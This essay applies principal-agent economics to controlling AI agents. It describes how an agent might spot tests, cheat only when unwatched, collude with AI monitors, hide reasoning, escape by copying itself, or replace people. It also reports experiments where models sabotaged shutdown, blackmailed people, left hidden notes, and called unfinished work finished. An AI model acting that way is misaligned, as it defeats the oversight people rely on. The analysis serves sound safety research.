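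Developers can observe a system's refusals in safe situations, where it has no real chance of taking power, but they also need to know what it will do in dangerous ones, where it has that chance. A secretly scheming system would behave well in the safe situations on purpose. Strange motives make this harder to rule out, because people cannot easily predict how such motives will apply to a new case. Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that, by late 2025, trained behaviour had carried over well to new situations, and he notes that critics who count the failures should also count these successes.

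His optimism therefore applies mainly to AI systems of intermediate ability, which would have few opportunities to go rogue and could help researchers find better methods. When systems are smarter than people and have strange motives, he calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on them to turn down power, and he thinks researchers should try very hard to avoid having to.

One reader of the essay objected that even the intermediate case is harder than human experience suggests. The reader argued that people keep rules largely because they want to think well of themselves, whereas ordinary training would teach an AI system to plan for results and add the rules only superficially. The coin-flip experiments fit this account of people, since many subjects turned down money they could have taken undetected. The experiments cannot show how deeply training instills a refusal in an AI system, or whether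 that refusal would hold against a temptation much larger than any in training.

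## Monitoring an agent whose work is hard to judge

An employer who cannot trust an agent to be honest can still try to catch him cheating and punish him. Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, worked out how much an agent must stand to lose for this to deter him. Their model concerns police officers and auditors who might take bribes, but the reasoning applies to any agent who can gain by cheating.

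### How much a cheat must have to lose

Suppose that an agent gains *T*, the temptation, by cheating, and that his employer catches him with probability *q*. If she does, he forfeits the gain and also loses a stake *D*. On average, cheating gains him (1 − *q*)*T* − *qD*, so honesty pays when

*D* ≥ *T*(1 − *q*) / *q*.

In the original model, which the economist Olken sets out in *Corruption Lecture 2*, the stake is the agent's wage minus what he could earn elsewhere. The formula is the special case of the betrayal condition in which the agent has no aversion to the act and succeeds with probability 1 − *q*.

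| Chance of catching the cheat (*q*) | Stake needed, as a multiple of the temptation | Largest temptation that a $100,000 stake deters |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | $100,000 |
| 20% | 4 | $25,000 |
| 5% | 19 | $5,300 |
| 1% | 99 | $1,000 |
| 0.1% | 999 | $100 |

The stake must also grow with the prize. If the owner of the house has a 20 per cent chance of catching her contractor, a stake of $32,000 will deter him from taking $8,000 from a supplier. His reputation might well be worth that much to him. Deterring him from taking the $400,000 building fund at the same odds would require a stake of $1.6 million. An agent's stake can't exceed the total value of everything it cares about, however large the prize.

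In principle, a large enough stake could replace monitoring almost entirely. Becker and Stigler suggested charging the agent an entry fee for a well-paid job, so that he would have a lot to lose without earning a rent overall. The employer could then save money by auditing very rarely. In practice, Olken notes, an employer who has collected large entry fees has a reason to dismiss people without cause.

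Some evidence suggests that monitoring and pay work together as the formula implies. Olken's *Corruption Lecture* describes a study by Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2003) of hospitals in Buenos Aires during a crackdown on corruption that began in 1996. The prices hospitals paid for identical supplies fell by about 15 per cent in the first nine months, when monitoring was most intense, and rose part of the way back when monitoring slackened. Hospitals with better-paid purchasing officers clearly paid less only in this later period. This makes sense if almost no wage is high enough to deter cheating without monitoring, and almost any wage is when monitoring is very strict.

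### Two field experiments

Daniel Nagin and colleagues (*Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*, 2002) tested the theory at a company whose call-centre staff asked people to donate to charity. Callers earned more if they reported more pledges, so they could raise their pay by inventing some. The company checked by phoning a sample of the supposed donors. For the experiment, it varied how many of the false claims it told staff about. This changed how closely they seemed to be watched, while the company continued to measure how much they cheated.

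Many of the callers made more false claims when monitoring seemed weaker, as Becker and Stigler's model predicts, but many others did not change their behavior. Those who made more false claims tended to think the company treated its staff badly.

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. The average project cost about $8,900, and the people running the projects could steal, for example by billing for rocks that nobody delivered. Each village normally had a 4 per cent chance of a government audit. Olken arranged for randomly chosen villages to learn, before building began, that auditors would certainly come and would present their findings at an open village meeting.

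To measure theft, engineers dug ten small holes in each finished road and estimated how much material it contained. Surveyors asked about local prices and wages, and Olken's team built four short roads of its own to find out how much material is lost in honest construction. In ordinary villages, 27.7 per cent of the reported spending on the main items was missing, compared with 19.2 per cent in villages that expected an audit. The difference for roads alone is not quite statistically significant by the usual standard, but it is when the drains and walls built alongside them are included.

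Neither experiment suggests that everyone cheats when it is safe. Even where an audit was unlikely, nearly three-quarters of the money went into the roads, which fits the restraint people showed in the coin-flip experiments. However, Olken measured how much money went missing, not how many people took it.

Even when an audit was certain, almost a fifth of the money still went missing, because an audit does not guarantee punishment. The auditors reported problems in 90 per cent of villages, but these were mostly lapses of procedure. Buying 300 sacks of cement without a receipt, for example, is suspicious but does not prove theft. Prosecutions of village officials were rare. In the formula, *q* is the chance of an audit multiplied by the chance that the auditors find proof and the chance that somebody acts on it. If those chances were 100, 50 and 10 per cent, *q* would be 5 per cent. Audits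 seem to have worked better where village heads had more to lose. Olken estimates that only about 6 per cent of spending was missing in audited villages whose head faced re-election within two years.

People also cheated where auditors were least likely to notice. Reported prices were close to true prices, which anyone could look up, and nearly all the missing money came from exaggerated quantities. The auditors inspected the books and the road but not the list of workers. In audited villages, the project head's relatives became about 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work, relative to other villagers. Olken interprets this as officials switching to another form of corruption, though he allows that they may have hired relatives because they trusted them to work hard.

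In another part of the experiment, Olken invited hundreds of villagers to the meetings where officials accounted for the money. Attendance rose by about 40 per cent, but total theft did not measurably fall. Officials stole less from the wages but just as much from the materials. Olken argues that villagers had a strong personal reason to check the wages, whereas each of them could leave checking the materials to somebody else.

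### Seeing an act and understanding it

A monitor must both observe an act and understand it. An owner who films her building site around the clock can see every load of concrete go in, but she won't notice that the mix is too weak unless she knows about concrete. Kolt points out that people often hire an agent because they lack his expertise, which also makes it hard for them to check his work. A company may be unable to tell whether an outside engineer has followed the safety standards. Some decisions, such as an investment adviser's choice of shares, may have no standard by which anyone could judge them at the time.

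She can partly avoid this problem by checking the result instead of the work behind it. An owner who knows nothing about wiring can still see whether the lights come on. This works best in mathematics, because a simple program can check a proof written in a formal language line by line, no matter how brilliant its author is. But a result that looks right can still be wrong. Faulty wiring can work for years before it starts a fire, and software can pass every test its buyer thought of and still contain a hidden weakness. She also can't rely on the agent's own report, because AI agents sometimes describe unfinished work as finished.

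As an agent becomes more skilled relative to the monitor, *q* falls most for work that she can judge only by understanding it. It may fall further than her average performance suggests, because a capable agent can choose the method of cheating that she is least likely to notice. Suppose there are 100 ways to pad an invoice and she would recognise 95 of them. A contractor who knows three of the 100, chosen at random, has a 14 per cent chance of knowing at least one that she would miss. An agent that knows all 100, and knows which ones she would recognise, can use one of the other five with no risk of being caught.

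Spot checks also work much better against shirking than against betrayal. Suppose the owner examines a random 2 per cent of an agent's actions and recognises any wrongdoing among them. If the agent skims a little money 100 times, she has about an 87 per cent chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of catching him at least once. If he can empty her account in a single action, the chance is only 2 per cent, and he would need to have 49 times as much to lose as he could take for the checks to deter him. She can improve these odds by examining every large payment, as long as she can tell in advance which actions are dangerous. She must also catch him before he can flee with the money, because a later audit will not recover it.

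### When checking costs more than doing

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model the whole economy around the cost of verifying work. In their model, the cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, but the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and experience. More and more tasks therefore become cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. Catalini and colleagues call these tasks the "Runaway Risk Zone".

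Principal-agent theory has been used to explain why the first popular AI products produced conversation, images and short pieces of code. People could check each of these in seconds. Longer and more consequential work takes much more effort to check, but competition still pushes companies to use AI for it.

A company might knowingly skip a check that would benefit society overall. Suppose an AI agent writes an engineering report for almost nothing, and an expert charges $300 to check it. One report in ten has a serious flaw, which the expert would always find. A flaw costs the company $1,000 and other people $9,000. On average, checking a report saves the company $100, which is less than the expert's fee, even though it saves the company and others $1,000 in total.

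A fixed number of checks also deters less as an agent produces more. If the company can make ten checks a week and its agent writes 20 reports, each report has a 50 per cent chance of being checked. If the agent writes 1,000, the chance is 1 per cent, and the stake needed to deter a single dishonest report rises from 1 to 99 times the temptation. Kolt adds that very capable agents may be hard to monitor because they take unintuitive actions and make decisions that are difficult to evaluate, such as how to run an online shop.

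Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of competent human monitors to shrink. Junior staff learn to judge work by doing its routine parts, so a company that automates those parts trains fewer future experts. Meanwhile, senior experts record what they know in a form developers can use to train AI systems.

The theory's most pessimistic results depend on verification remaining limited by human time. Computers can already check formal proofs, and better tools may let them check other work too. Catalini and colleagues themselves argue that society can avoid the worst outcomes by investing in verification as fast as in AI. But some human judgement is hard to remove even in the best case. A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes a statement about a bridge, but somebody still has to decide whether that statement means the bridge is safe.

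### Agents that recognise a test

Inspections and trial tasks are informative only if the agent behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Human agents often behave better when they know they are being inspected, as when a restaurant cleans its kitchen before a visit. An AI agent could use small clues, such as an artificial name or an implausibly convenient opportunity, to tell test tasks from real ones.

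Suppose that 20 per cent of an agent's tasks are tests and that it always gets caught if it cheats on one. If it cannot tell the difference, *q* is 0.2 and the stake must be 4 times the temptation. Now suppose it recognises 90 per cent of the tests and mistakes 10 per cent of the real tasks for tests. When a task looks real, the chance that it is a test is

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 0.027,

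so the stake must be 36 times the temptation. If it cheats whenever a task looks real, its developer will see it cheat in 10 per cent of tests, while it actually cheats in 90 per cent of real tasks.

If an agent behaves well only when it recognises a test, the developer gets a false picture of it as well as a weaker deterrent. A good test record is therefore better evidence about an agent that cannot recognise tests than about one that can. Recognising a test is not itself a sign of bad intentions, because an honest agent may also notice one and carry on as before.

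An agent's uncertainty about whether it is being tested can also help the developer. If it suspects that every tempting opportunity is a trap, it will behave well even when nobody is watching. But developers can stage small temptations more convincingly than enormous ones, so the agent is likely to be least suspicious of the largest real opportunities, where the formula requires the most. A patient agent can also behave perfectly for years while it waits for an opportunity that no tester could have staged, unless it expects the developer to replace it first.

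### AI systems that monitor one another

Kolt cites the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price, who argue that it is circular to ask people to monitor systems meant to outperform people. The European Union's AI Act nevertheless requires human oversight in some contexts. Kolt describes having AI agents monitor other AI agents as a promising but potentially perilous alternative. AI monitors could read everything an agent does as fast as it works, and may understand what a person could not.

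Catalini and colleagues warn that this can produce false confidence, because AI systems may share blind spots. Suppose each monitor misses a certain kind of cheating one time in five. If their mistakes are independent, three monitors will all miss it less than 1 per cent of the time. If they are copies of one system, all three may miss it whenever one does, in which case the second and third add nothing.

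A monitor might also notice the cheating and keep quiet because it shares the agent's goals. Suppose the owner thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that all her AI monitors would side with the agent. Adding more of the same monitors wouldn't reduce that chance. She also can't treat it as a 90 per cent chance of deterrence, because the uncertainty is hers and the agent may know whether the monitors would side with it. If it knows they will cover for it, its *q* is zero.

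Human monitoring can fail in a similar way. Olken recounts an experiment by Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster (2008), in which a charity in India used time clocks to record whether nurses came to work and the government penalised those who did not. In the first six months, nurses were up to 24 percentage points more likely to be present. They then began to report many more excused absences, which the health administration accepted. By 16 months, the clocks made essentially no difference. Kolt observes that monitoring only identifies a problem, and somebody else has to act on it.

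Olken also gives a simple model of what happens when the people who should catch cheats are cheating themselves. Let *c* be the share of officials who are corrupt, and let *q* equal 1 − *c*. An official then cheats if

*D* < *T* × *c* / (1 − *c*).

If the stake is twice the temptation, an official does better by staying honest while fewer than two-thirds of officials are corrupt, and by cheating once more than two-thirds are. Identical officials on the same wages could therefore end up almost all honest or almost all corrupt, depending on how many were corrupt at the start. In this model, a temporary crackdown can have a permanent effect. AI agents that monitored one another could also settle into either state. If they were copies that changed their conduct together, they could switch between the two without a period in which some were corrupt and the rest still reported them.

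Developers can reduce these risks by using monitors from a different company, which may have different faults. They can also use an older and weaker system, which is less able to deceive them but also understands less of what it sees. Another method is to plant known examples of cheating and measure how many a monitor reports, although a disloyal monitor that recognised the planted examples would report those and ignore the real ones.

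### Ways in which AI agents are easier to watch

Employers can easily monitor AI agents in ways that would be impossible, illegal or intolerable with human staff. For example, they can log every file an agent opens and every message it sends. Nick Leeson could hide his losses at Barings because he supervised the people who kept the records, but a company can store an AI agent's log where the agent cannot alter it. The company can also re-examine the log years later with better tools. However, someone must still find the right entry among millions and understand it.

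Developers can also run the same agent many times from the same starting point. Employers can't do this with a person, who remembers earlier trials and becomes suspicious. For example, a developer could give 1,000 copies of an agent the same invoices and tell only half of them that an auditor will look at the results. If the other half padded the invoices more often, and the agents believed what they read, the developer would have learned in an afternoon that the agent cheats more when it doesn't expect an audit. Nagin and colleagues needed a field experiment to study this in people.

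A developer can estimate an agent's reliability by running repeated trials. If the agent cheats in none of 3,000 independent trials, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that it cheats less than once in 1,000 such tasks. But an agent that does a million similar tasks could still cheat nearly 1,000 times, and the estimate does not apply to situations unlike those in the trials.

Finally, many AI systems write out intermediate reasoning in ordinary language before they act, and a monitor can read it, whereas an employer can't read an employee's thoughts. If an agent needs to write down a plan to deceive someone in order to carry it out, the monitor may catch the plan before it does any harm, and doesn't have to infer the agent's motive from its conduct. But the written reasoning may leave out what determined the decision. Developers could make this worse by training a system until its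 reasoning looks innocent, which might teach it to omit the incriminating parts. A more capable system may also be able to plan more without writing anything down, so this kind of monitoring could become less reliable as agents become more dangerous.

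## Outside options, dismissal and enforceable agreements

For most employees, the main deterrent to shirking is the risk of losing their job. An employer can dismiss a worker caught slacking, but this hurts him only if whatever he does next is worse. A waiter who can get an identical job across the street the same afternoon loses nothing by being fired, so watching him closely won't deter him from slacking.

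### The no-shirking wage

Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, calculated how much employers have to pay to make dismissal hurt. In their model all workers are identical. Each one either works, at some cost to himself, or shirks at no cost, and employers dismiss anyone they catch shirking. A worker does not shirk if

*w* ≥ *w*₀ + *e* + *e*(*a* + *b* + *r*) / *q*.

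Here *w* is the wage, *w*₀ is what the worker receives while out of work, such as unemployment benefit, and *e* is how much he dislikes the effort, measured in the same units as the wage. The other symbols are yearly rates. An employer catches a shirker at rate *q*, an unemployed worker finds a job at rate *a*, and jobs end for reasons other than shirking, such as a family move, at rate *b*. If something happens at a rate of 0.5 a year, it takes two years to happen on average. The worker's discount rate, *r*, measures how much less he values income the later it arrives.

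The formula follows from two steps. Let *J* be how much better off a worker is with a job than without one. Shirking saves him *e* a year but puts *J* at risk at rate *q*, so he works only if *qJ* is at least *e*. A job gives him *w* − *e* − *w*₀ a year more than unemployment does, but this advantage is temporary, because he might have lost the job anyway or soon found another. Allowing for this and for discounting,

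*J* = (*w* − *e* − *w*₀) / (*a* + *b* + *r*).

Setting *J* to at least *e*/*q* gives the wage.

Suppose *w*₀ is 20, *e* is 10, *b* is 0.1, *r* is 0.05 and *q* is 0.5. The table shows how the wage depends on how quickly a dismissed worker finds another job. The unemployment rate is *b*/(*a* + *b*), the level at which as many people find jobs as lose them.

| Job-finding rate (*a*) | Average time out of work | Unemployment rate | Wage needed |
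|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 years | 17% | 43 |
| 1 | 1 year | 9% | 53 |
| 5 | 10 weeks | 2% | 133 |
| 52 | 1 week | 0.2% | 1,073 |

Dismissal must cost the worker 20 (*e*/*q*) in every row. If he will be out of work for only a week, he loses that much only if his job is extremely well paid.

In the model, no wage can deter shirking if dismissed workers find new jobs instantly, so full employment is impossible without shirking. Each firm tries to pay more than the others to make its jobs worth keeping. As wages rise everywhere, firms hire fewer people, and the resulting unemployment means that dismissed workers lose wages while they look for another job. The unemployed would work for less, but no employer would believe their promise not to shirk at the lower wage.

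Shapiro and Stiglitz mention other things besides unemployment that can make dismissal hurt: moving expenses, the cost of searching for work, and skills that are useful to only one employer. Fear of a bad reputation could also discipline workers, but their model leaves this out by treating all workers as identical. They think the threat of unemployment matters most in low-paid manual work, where employers give less weight to a worker's history.

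An entry fee like the one Becker and Stigler suggested could also make dismissal costly, but Shapiro and Stiglitz point out that many workers could not afford it. Entry fees also tempt employers to dismiss people unfairly. So does pay that rises with seniority, because a firm can save money by dismissing people just before their better-paid years begin. The worker therefore has to trust the employer as well.

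### Agreements that hold without a court

A court can make a client pay for a finished roof, but it can seldom tell whether a consultant tried hard. MacLeod and Malcomson (1989) call an agreement an "implicit contract" if the law cannot enforce some of its terms. An ordinary job is partly an implicit contract, in which the employee is supposed to work properly and the employer is supposed to keep him on if he does. Such an agreement is self-enforcing if both sides do better by keeping it. MacLeod and Malcomson trace the unemployment in Shapiro and Stiglitz's model to the need for employment agreements to be self-enforcing.

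An agreement can enforce itself when future dealings are worth more than cheating now. Suppose an owner promises her builder a $30,000 bonus for careful work, which no court could judge. Keeping him gains her $5,000 a year compared with hiring someone else. If she values each year's gain at 90 per cent of the previous year's, the future gains are worth

$5,000 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = $45,000,

so she pays the bonus to keep him. If she values each year's gain at only 80 per cent of the previous year's, they are worth $20,000 and she keeps the bonus. The builder can work this out in advance, so he doesn't take the extra care.

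Levin (2003), in *Relational Incentive Contracts*, showed that the need for self-enforcement limits how much pay a principal can promise in agreements of this kind. When the agent's effort is hidden, the best contract has just two levels of pay, and the same simple terms can often apply in every period.

Outside options determine how much continuing a relationship is worth. The owner's $5,000 is what she gains over her next-best builder, and it disappears if an equally good one becomes available. She may also hide such an alternative. *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships*, a 2012 article, shows that a principal with the bargaining power wants to understate her outside option so that the agent believes she needs him and works hard for a promised payment, which she then does not make.

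### The Dutch East India Company

The Dutch East India Company's directors in the Netherlands could wait more than a year for their agents in Asia to reply to a letter, while those agents traded on their own account alongside the Company's business.

In *Principals and Agents, Colonialists and Company Men* (1996), the sociologist Julia Adams studied how the directors of the Dutch East India Company lost control of their servants. The directors could restrain them fairly well as long as the servants had few other ways to trade in Asia or send money home. In the eighteenth century, the growing English East India Company gave the servants an alternative. They could do business with English traders and send their profits to Europe through English channels, where the directors could not easily see or stop them. They could also keep their posts and use them for private gain, because they could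 continue trading even if they were dismissed.

In the wage formula, this is a rise in *w*₀. In the first row of the table, if the income available without the job rises from 20 to 60, the wage needed rises from 43 to 83. If the employer keeps paying 43, people who used to work will now shirk, even though their characters and her inspections haven't changed.

The Company had long tolerated some private trade because the hope of a fortune attracted recruits to a dangerous posting. Private trade became a problem where it overlapped with the Company's monopolies, which Nierstrasz (2008), in *In the shadow of the company*, calls a "danger zone". Personnel records of more than half a million of the Company's seafarers suggest that monitoring reduced desertion while the Company kept private trade subordinate to its own hierarchy, but that social bonds worked better once it put private trade first.

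The Company also suffered from debt and a war with Britain in the 1780s, so the English alternative explains its loss of control over its servants better than it explains its collapse. For the comparison with AI, it matters that the servants could escape their employer's discipline without becoming powerful themselves, because their alternative was another powerful organisation.

### What an AI system could do instead

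An AI system deployed today has no lawful alternative employer. It cannot resign or open a bank account in its own right, and if its operator stops using it, it does nothing. In the formula, *a* and *w*₀ are therefore both zero. With the other numbers unchanged, the wage needed is 13, only 3 more than the cost of effort. By this calculation, an AI agent should be very easy to discipline, provided that it wants to remain in use and the operator can give it something it values.

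This weak position has a drawback for the principal. A human employee who finds a better job can resign without taking the employer's property. An AI system can leave only by copying itself somewhere its operator does not control, so it cannot leave without betraying the operator. Giving it a legal way to leave might therefore make betrayal less attractive. Suppose that a system about to be replaced values deletion at 0 and an escape attempt, allowing for the risk of failure, at 4. It will try to escape unless its developer credibly offers something better, such as a retirement that it values at 5. But the same offer makes dismissal less bad for the system, which weakens the deterrent against ordinary shirking.

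A superhuman agent might do well without a principal. It could sell software or trade shares under false names, rent computers with the proceeds, and hire people who did not know they were working for an AI. If it could sell its work for almost as much as its principal earns from that work, she would have to give it almost all of those earnings to make it stay. She would keep some bargaining power only if she controlled something it still needed, such as a data centre, a licence or the trust of her customers.

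Less capable systems might have an alternative sooner if a hostile government or a criminal group offered to host them, much as the English traders helped the Dutch servants. The principal might also misjudge how good a system's alternatives are. The 2012 article on relational contracts concerns a principal who hides her outside option, but an agent can have a similar motive to hide its own. A system that could manage on its own would benefit from appearing dependent, since its operator would otherwise restrict it.

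### Dismissal, retraining and deletion

Suppose an AI system runs as 10,000 copies and an operator stops one for cheating. How much is lost depends on what the system cares about. If it cares about some result in the world that all the copies are promoting, it loses one ten-thousandth of its workforce. If each copy cares only about its own continued operation, the one that cheated loses all its remaining running time, which may be very little if it was going to stop at the end of the task anyway.

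The developer can increase the penalty by withdrawing every copy at once. But she would then lose 10,000 workers because of one offence, so the system may doubt that she would do it.

Retraining has no close human equivalent. In Shapiro and Stiglitz's model, employers dismiss shirkers because the only other punishment, a pay cut, would just lead the worker to shirk again. A developer who catches an AI system cheating can try to change what it wants. If this removes its motive to cheat, retraining works even if the system doesn't fear it. But a system that cares about its present goals has reason to avoid retraining, since its successor will pursue different ones. The prospect of retraining can deter such a system from cheating, or lead it to cheat only when nobody will find out.

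Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, ask whether AI agents will let people change the agents' preferences. They cite experiments in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a mechanism for switching it off, and one of Anthropic's Claude models tended to blackmail people it believed were trying to shut it down. In another safety test, a Claude model that expected to lose its memory tried to leave hidden notes for its future instances. These tests show that models can act as if they want to avoid shutdown or memory loss. For either to work as a penalty, models would also have to behave well in order to avoid it, which the tests do not show.

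Deletion is the harshest of these penalties, but it doesn't deter a system that cares only about finishing its present task. It is also a poor penalty for small offences, because a system that expects deletion for padding an invoice has nothing more to lose by emptying the account. This is partly why legal systems usually reserve their harshest punishments for the worst crimes. Deletion is also final only if no copy survives, and a system capable of betrayal may have made one beforehand.

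Hadfield and Koh also consider penalties a court might impose. The law could require each AI agent to have a registered human owner who is liable for what it does, but courts are usually reluctant to hold people liable for acts they could neither foresee nor prevent. The law could instead treat the agent as a legal person that others could sue in its own name, as they can a company. The agent would then need assets that a court could seize. Liability gives a human owner a reason to be careful, but the threat of seizure deters the agent only if it values its assets.

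A public record of each agent's conduct could also let others refuse to deal with one that has broken an agreement. Human traders have long relied on such records, but an AI agent might erase or falsify its own. Hadfield and Koh cite a 2025 model by the economist Pei in which people can manipulate their records. In the model, cooperation always breaks down among long-lived agents but sometimes survives among those with medium-length lives. An AI agent might also start again as a fresh copy with a clean record, so registration would have to identify the underlying system as well as the name it trades under.

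### When people could enforce an agreement with AI

Stuart Armstrong objected to Hanson's argument because agency models assume enforceable contracts, and human institutions might not be able to enforce contracts against advanced AI. Carlier and Davidson partly agreed. They think enforcement is plausible while AI systems are about as clever as people, or later if people can use powerful AI systems to enforce contracts against other AI systems, but not if AI systems become too strong for human institutions to punish, for example because their abilities grow very quickly.

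Carlier and Davidson also argue, crediting Ben Garfinkel, that people who could not enforce contracts with AI systems would soon notice and stop using the systems, so we should expect people to be able to enforce contracts with the AI systems they do use. One reader replied that this assumes part of what is in dispute. The argument works well for an agent that breaks small agreements from the start, since its users will get poor service and leave, but badly for one that keeps every small agreement until it can profitably break a large one. People who notice the problem might also be unable to stop using the systems if their competitors carry on.

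Carlier and Davidson doubt that self-enforcing agreements, which need no courts, would fill the gap. An AI system that the police and the army cannot restrain probably has little to gain from further dealings with people, because it could copy itself to do the work, force people to do it, or cooperate with other AI systems instead. In the builder's case, this is like cutting the $5,000 a year to zero. The agreement then fails even if the agent does not discount the future at all, because it has no future gains to lose by breaking it.

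### Cooperation through trade or through shared values

Matthew Barnett, who writes on the economics of AI, is more hopeful. He says an AI system might try to do what a person wants either because it shares the person's values or because it is trading with the person to their mutual benefit. A system that wants only to make paperclips could still work for wages and spend them on paperclips.

Barnett thinks the second kind of cooperation is much easier to achieve. If small differences in values become disastrous under strong optimisation, shared values might have to match almost perfectly, whereas trade needs only a setting in which both sides gain from keeping their agreements. He imagines AI systems that own property and sell their labour. Greater skill would earn them higher wages, so they would have no need to steal. People would live on their capital and legal privileges such as welfare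 payments.

He gives several reasons why AI systems would leave this wealth alone. They would inherit human norms, like those that keep people today from robbing pensioners who could not physically defend themselves. They would value the rule of law because it lets them make long-term plans. Newer systems will make each one obsolete, so each would also fear being the next to lose out, a fear that Assadi's argument shares. And an attempted takeover might fail, especially since each additional ally makes exposure more likely.

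Barnett adds that war usually wastes resources, so both sides can do better by compromising. This is true, but it doesn't determine how much each side gets. Suppose that people and AI systems are dividing resources worth 100, that a war would destroy 10, and that the AI systems would win it nine times in ten and take whatever was left. On average, they would get 81 from fighting and people would get 9. Both sides would therefore prefer any peaceful division that gives people between 9 and 19 to war. If people own 60 at the start, the AI systems could demand most of it and still leave them better off than war would. Barnett's scenario protects people's existing wealth only if a takeover is unlikely to succeed or if AI systems have other reasons to respect property.

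Barnett accepts that values may still matter, because AI systems may need to absorb some human culture and be inclined to compromise. A reader suggested dividing alignment into degrees, from perfectly shared values down to an unwillingness to exterminate humanity. Perfect agreement may be impossible, but people can trade with a system that at least refuses to kill them, without fearing that a power struggle would destroy them.

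### Thompson's model of a predatory superintelligence

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, argues that trade or self-interest could protect people from an AI system that does not care about them at all. The AI system in his model wants to make paperclips and needs zinc that people own. He starts with people in a fairly strong position and weakens it step by step.

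At first, people can punish theft. The system steals if it can get away with it, but it prefers trading to stealing and being punished. People will punish a theft only if that costs them less than tolerating it. If a theft would cost them 100 and punishing it would cost 60, the threat is credible and the system buys its zinc. If punishing it would cost 150, they would tolerate the theft, and the system can predict this, so it steals. Thompson compares this to societies that tolerate some crime because stopping all of it would be too expensive.

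He then supposes that the system is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals. People can move part of their zinc production to a rival's territory if the local system takes too much. It can seize everything at once for a gain of *X*, after which people flee and it gets only *Z* each year. Or it can skim a smaller amount, *Y*, every year, leaving people enough to make them stay. If it values next year's gain at *δ* times this year's, it skims as long as

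*δ*(*X* − *Z*) ≥ *X* − *Y*.

For example, if *X* is 100, *Y* is 40 and *Z* is 10, it skims whenever *δ* is at least two-thirds. The result depends on the rival taking less than the local system would, and on the systems not colluding.

If the system has no rivals, people have no other system to turn to. Thompson uses the economist Mancur Olson's idea that a secure ruler has an interest in his subjects' prosperity because he taxes it. People who lose everything have little reason to mine more zinc, so a patient system taxes them instead of taking everything. Thompson expects the system to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. The same inequality applies, with *Y* now a tax and *Z* what the system gets each year from people who have given up. The system might also promise to limit its taxes so that people produce more.

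Finally, Thompson removes this long-term interest by giving the system only one chance to take anything. People now produce just enough to live on, so there is almost nothing to steal. If the system wants more zinc, it has to pay in advance and wait for delivery. It pays if the zinc, discounted for the wait, is worth at least as much to it as leaving people alone. If the zinc is worth 50 and ignoring people is worth 40, it pays if the discount is no more than a fifth. Otherwise it ignores them and they remain poor. He took this idea from the economist Peter Leeson's work on trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa.

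Thompson concludes that the worst outcome happens only if people cannot punish the system, they cannot leave it, and the system is impatient. This corrects the idea that a powerful and indifferent agent must destroy whatever it can. But the outcomes that he counts as avoiding catastrophe can be grim. He acknowledges that the logic of taxation also fits slavery, where a patient owner would feed and educate people only as far as this raised their output.

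### Whether human output stays worth having

Apart from the threat of punishment, every protection in Thompson's model works because the system wants something that people will produce in future. He defends this assumption with the principle of comparative advantage. Even if the system is better than people at everything, its time may be better spent on interstellar engineering than on mining zinc. Suppose an hour of its time yields either 100 tonnes of zinc or a design worth 1,000 tonnes, while a person's hour yields one tonne. For each tonne it mines itself, the system gives up designs worth 10 tonnes, so it gains by leaving the mining to people.

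This reasoning treats the system's time as fixed. If the system can build simple mining machines, it has to compare the resources needed for another machine with those needed to keep a person alive. Horses could still pull carts after farmers bought tractors, but most farmers stopped keeping them because their feed and pasture cost more than their work was worth. A person likewise needs land, food and energy, which a superhuman agent might use more productively. The agent may also want the zinc ore itself, and in that case people would gain no bargaining power by refusing to work, because the ore is there whether or not they agree to mine it.

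Patience can even become dangerous. Suppose the system in the earlier example gets 40 a year by taxing people, but could spend 500 once on machines that would use the same resources to give it 70 a year from the following year. Replacing people gains it 30 a year, and is worth the cost if

30*δ* / (1 − *δ*) > 500,

which means a *δ* above about 0.94. An impatient system robs people, a moderately patient one taxes them, and a very patient one replaces them. The long lifespan that Thompson finds reassuring makes replacement more likely, once a system can afford the machines.

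People might lose their place in the economy even without theft. Hadfield and Koh describe a 2023 model by the economists Ely and Szentes in which AI can produce either goods for people or more copies of itself. Some machines tend to multiply faster than they should, and buyers cannot perfectly tell them apart from machines that work properly. In every stable equilibrium, the fast-multiplying machines take over, all economic activity consists of AI producing AI, and human consumption falls to zero. Better inspection might prevent this, but the market does not correct the problem by itself.

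Thompson does consider a system that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, for example through pollution. He suggests people could pay it to stop, if the terms were cheap enough to define and enforce, and notes that greater harm gives them more reason to pay. Yet it is hard to see what they could offer a system that does not value their work and could take their property. They would also have no way to make it keep the bargain.

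His agent gives human welfare no weight at all, whereas a partly misaligned one gives it some. If the system in the replacement example counted removing people as a loss of more than 30 a year, it would keep them no matter how patient it was. Its values would then protect people, and this protection would matter most once they had nothing left to trade.

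## Agents able to replace their principal

Stuart Armstrong answered Hanson's example of the rich child with historical cases of child kings. Edward V of England was twelve when his uncle and protector took his throne as Richard III in 1483, and Richard probably had him killed. Athittayawong was ten when he became king of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, and his chief minister deposed him after 36 days. Armstrong also mentioned the Guangxu Emperor of China, whom the Empress Dowager Cixi put under house arrest as an adult, and added that advisers have deposed many adult kings, emperors and tsars.

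Armstrong argued that Hanson had taken his evidence from economics, where institutions are strong and usually punish an agent who goes too far. In politics, agents have often betrayed their principals completely when they could get away with it. He concluded that Hanson's argument depends entirely on enforceability, that is, on institutions or rivals keeping AI agents in check.

### How often agents depose rulers

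A list of deposed child rulers cannot show that a gap in ability is dangerous, because it omits the child rulers who kept their thrones. One participant in the discussion said that only a comparison of rates would help. If ministers depose 10% of child rulers and 10% of adult rulers, a ruler's inexperience adds nothing to the danger. Armstrong replied that he had used children only because Hanson had, and that he meant deposition as an example of an agency problem economists seldom list.

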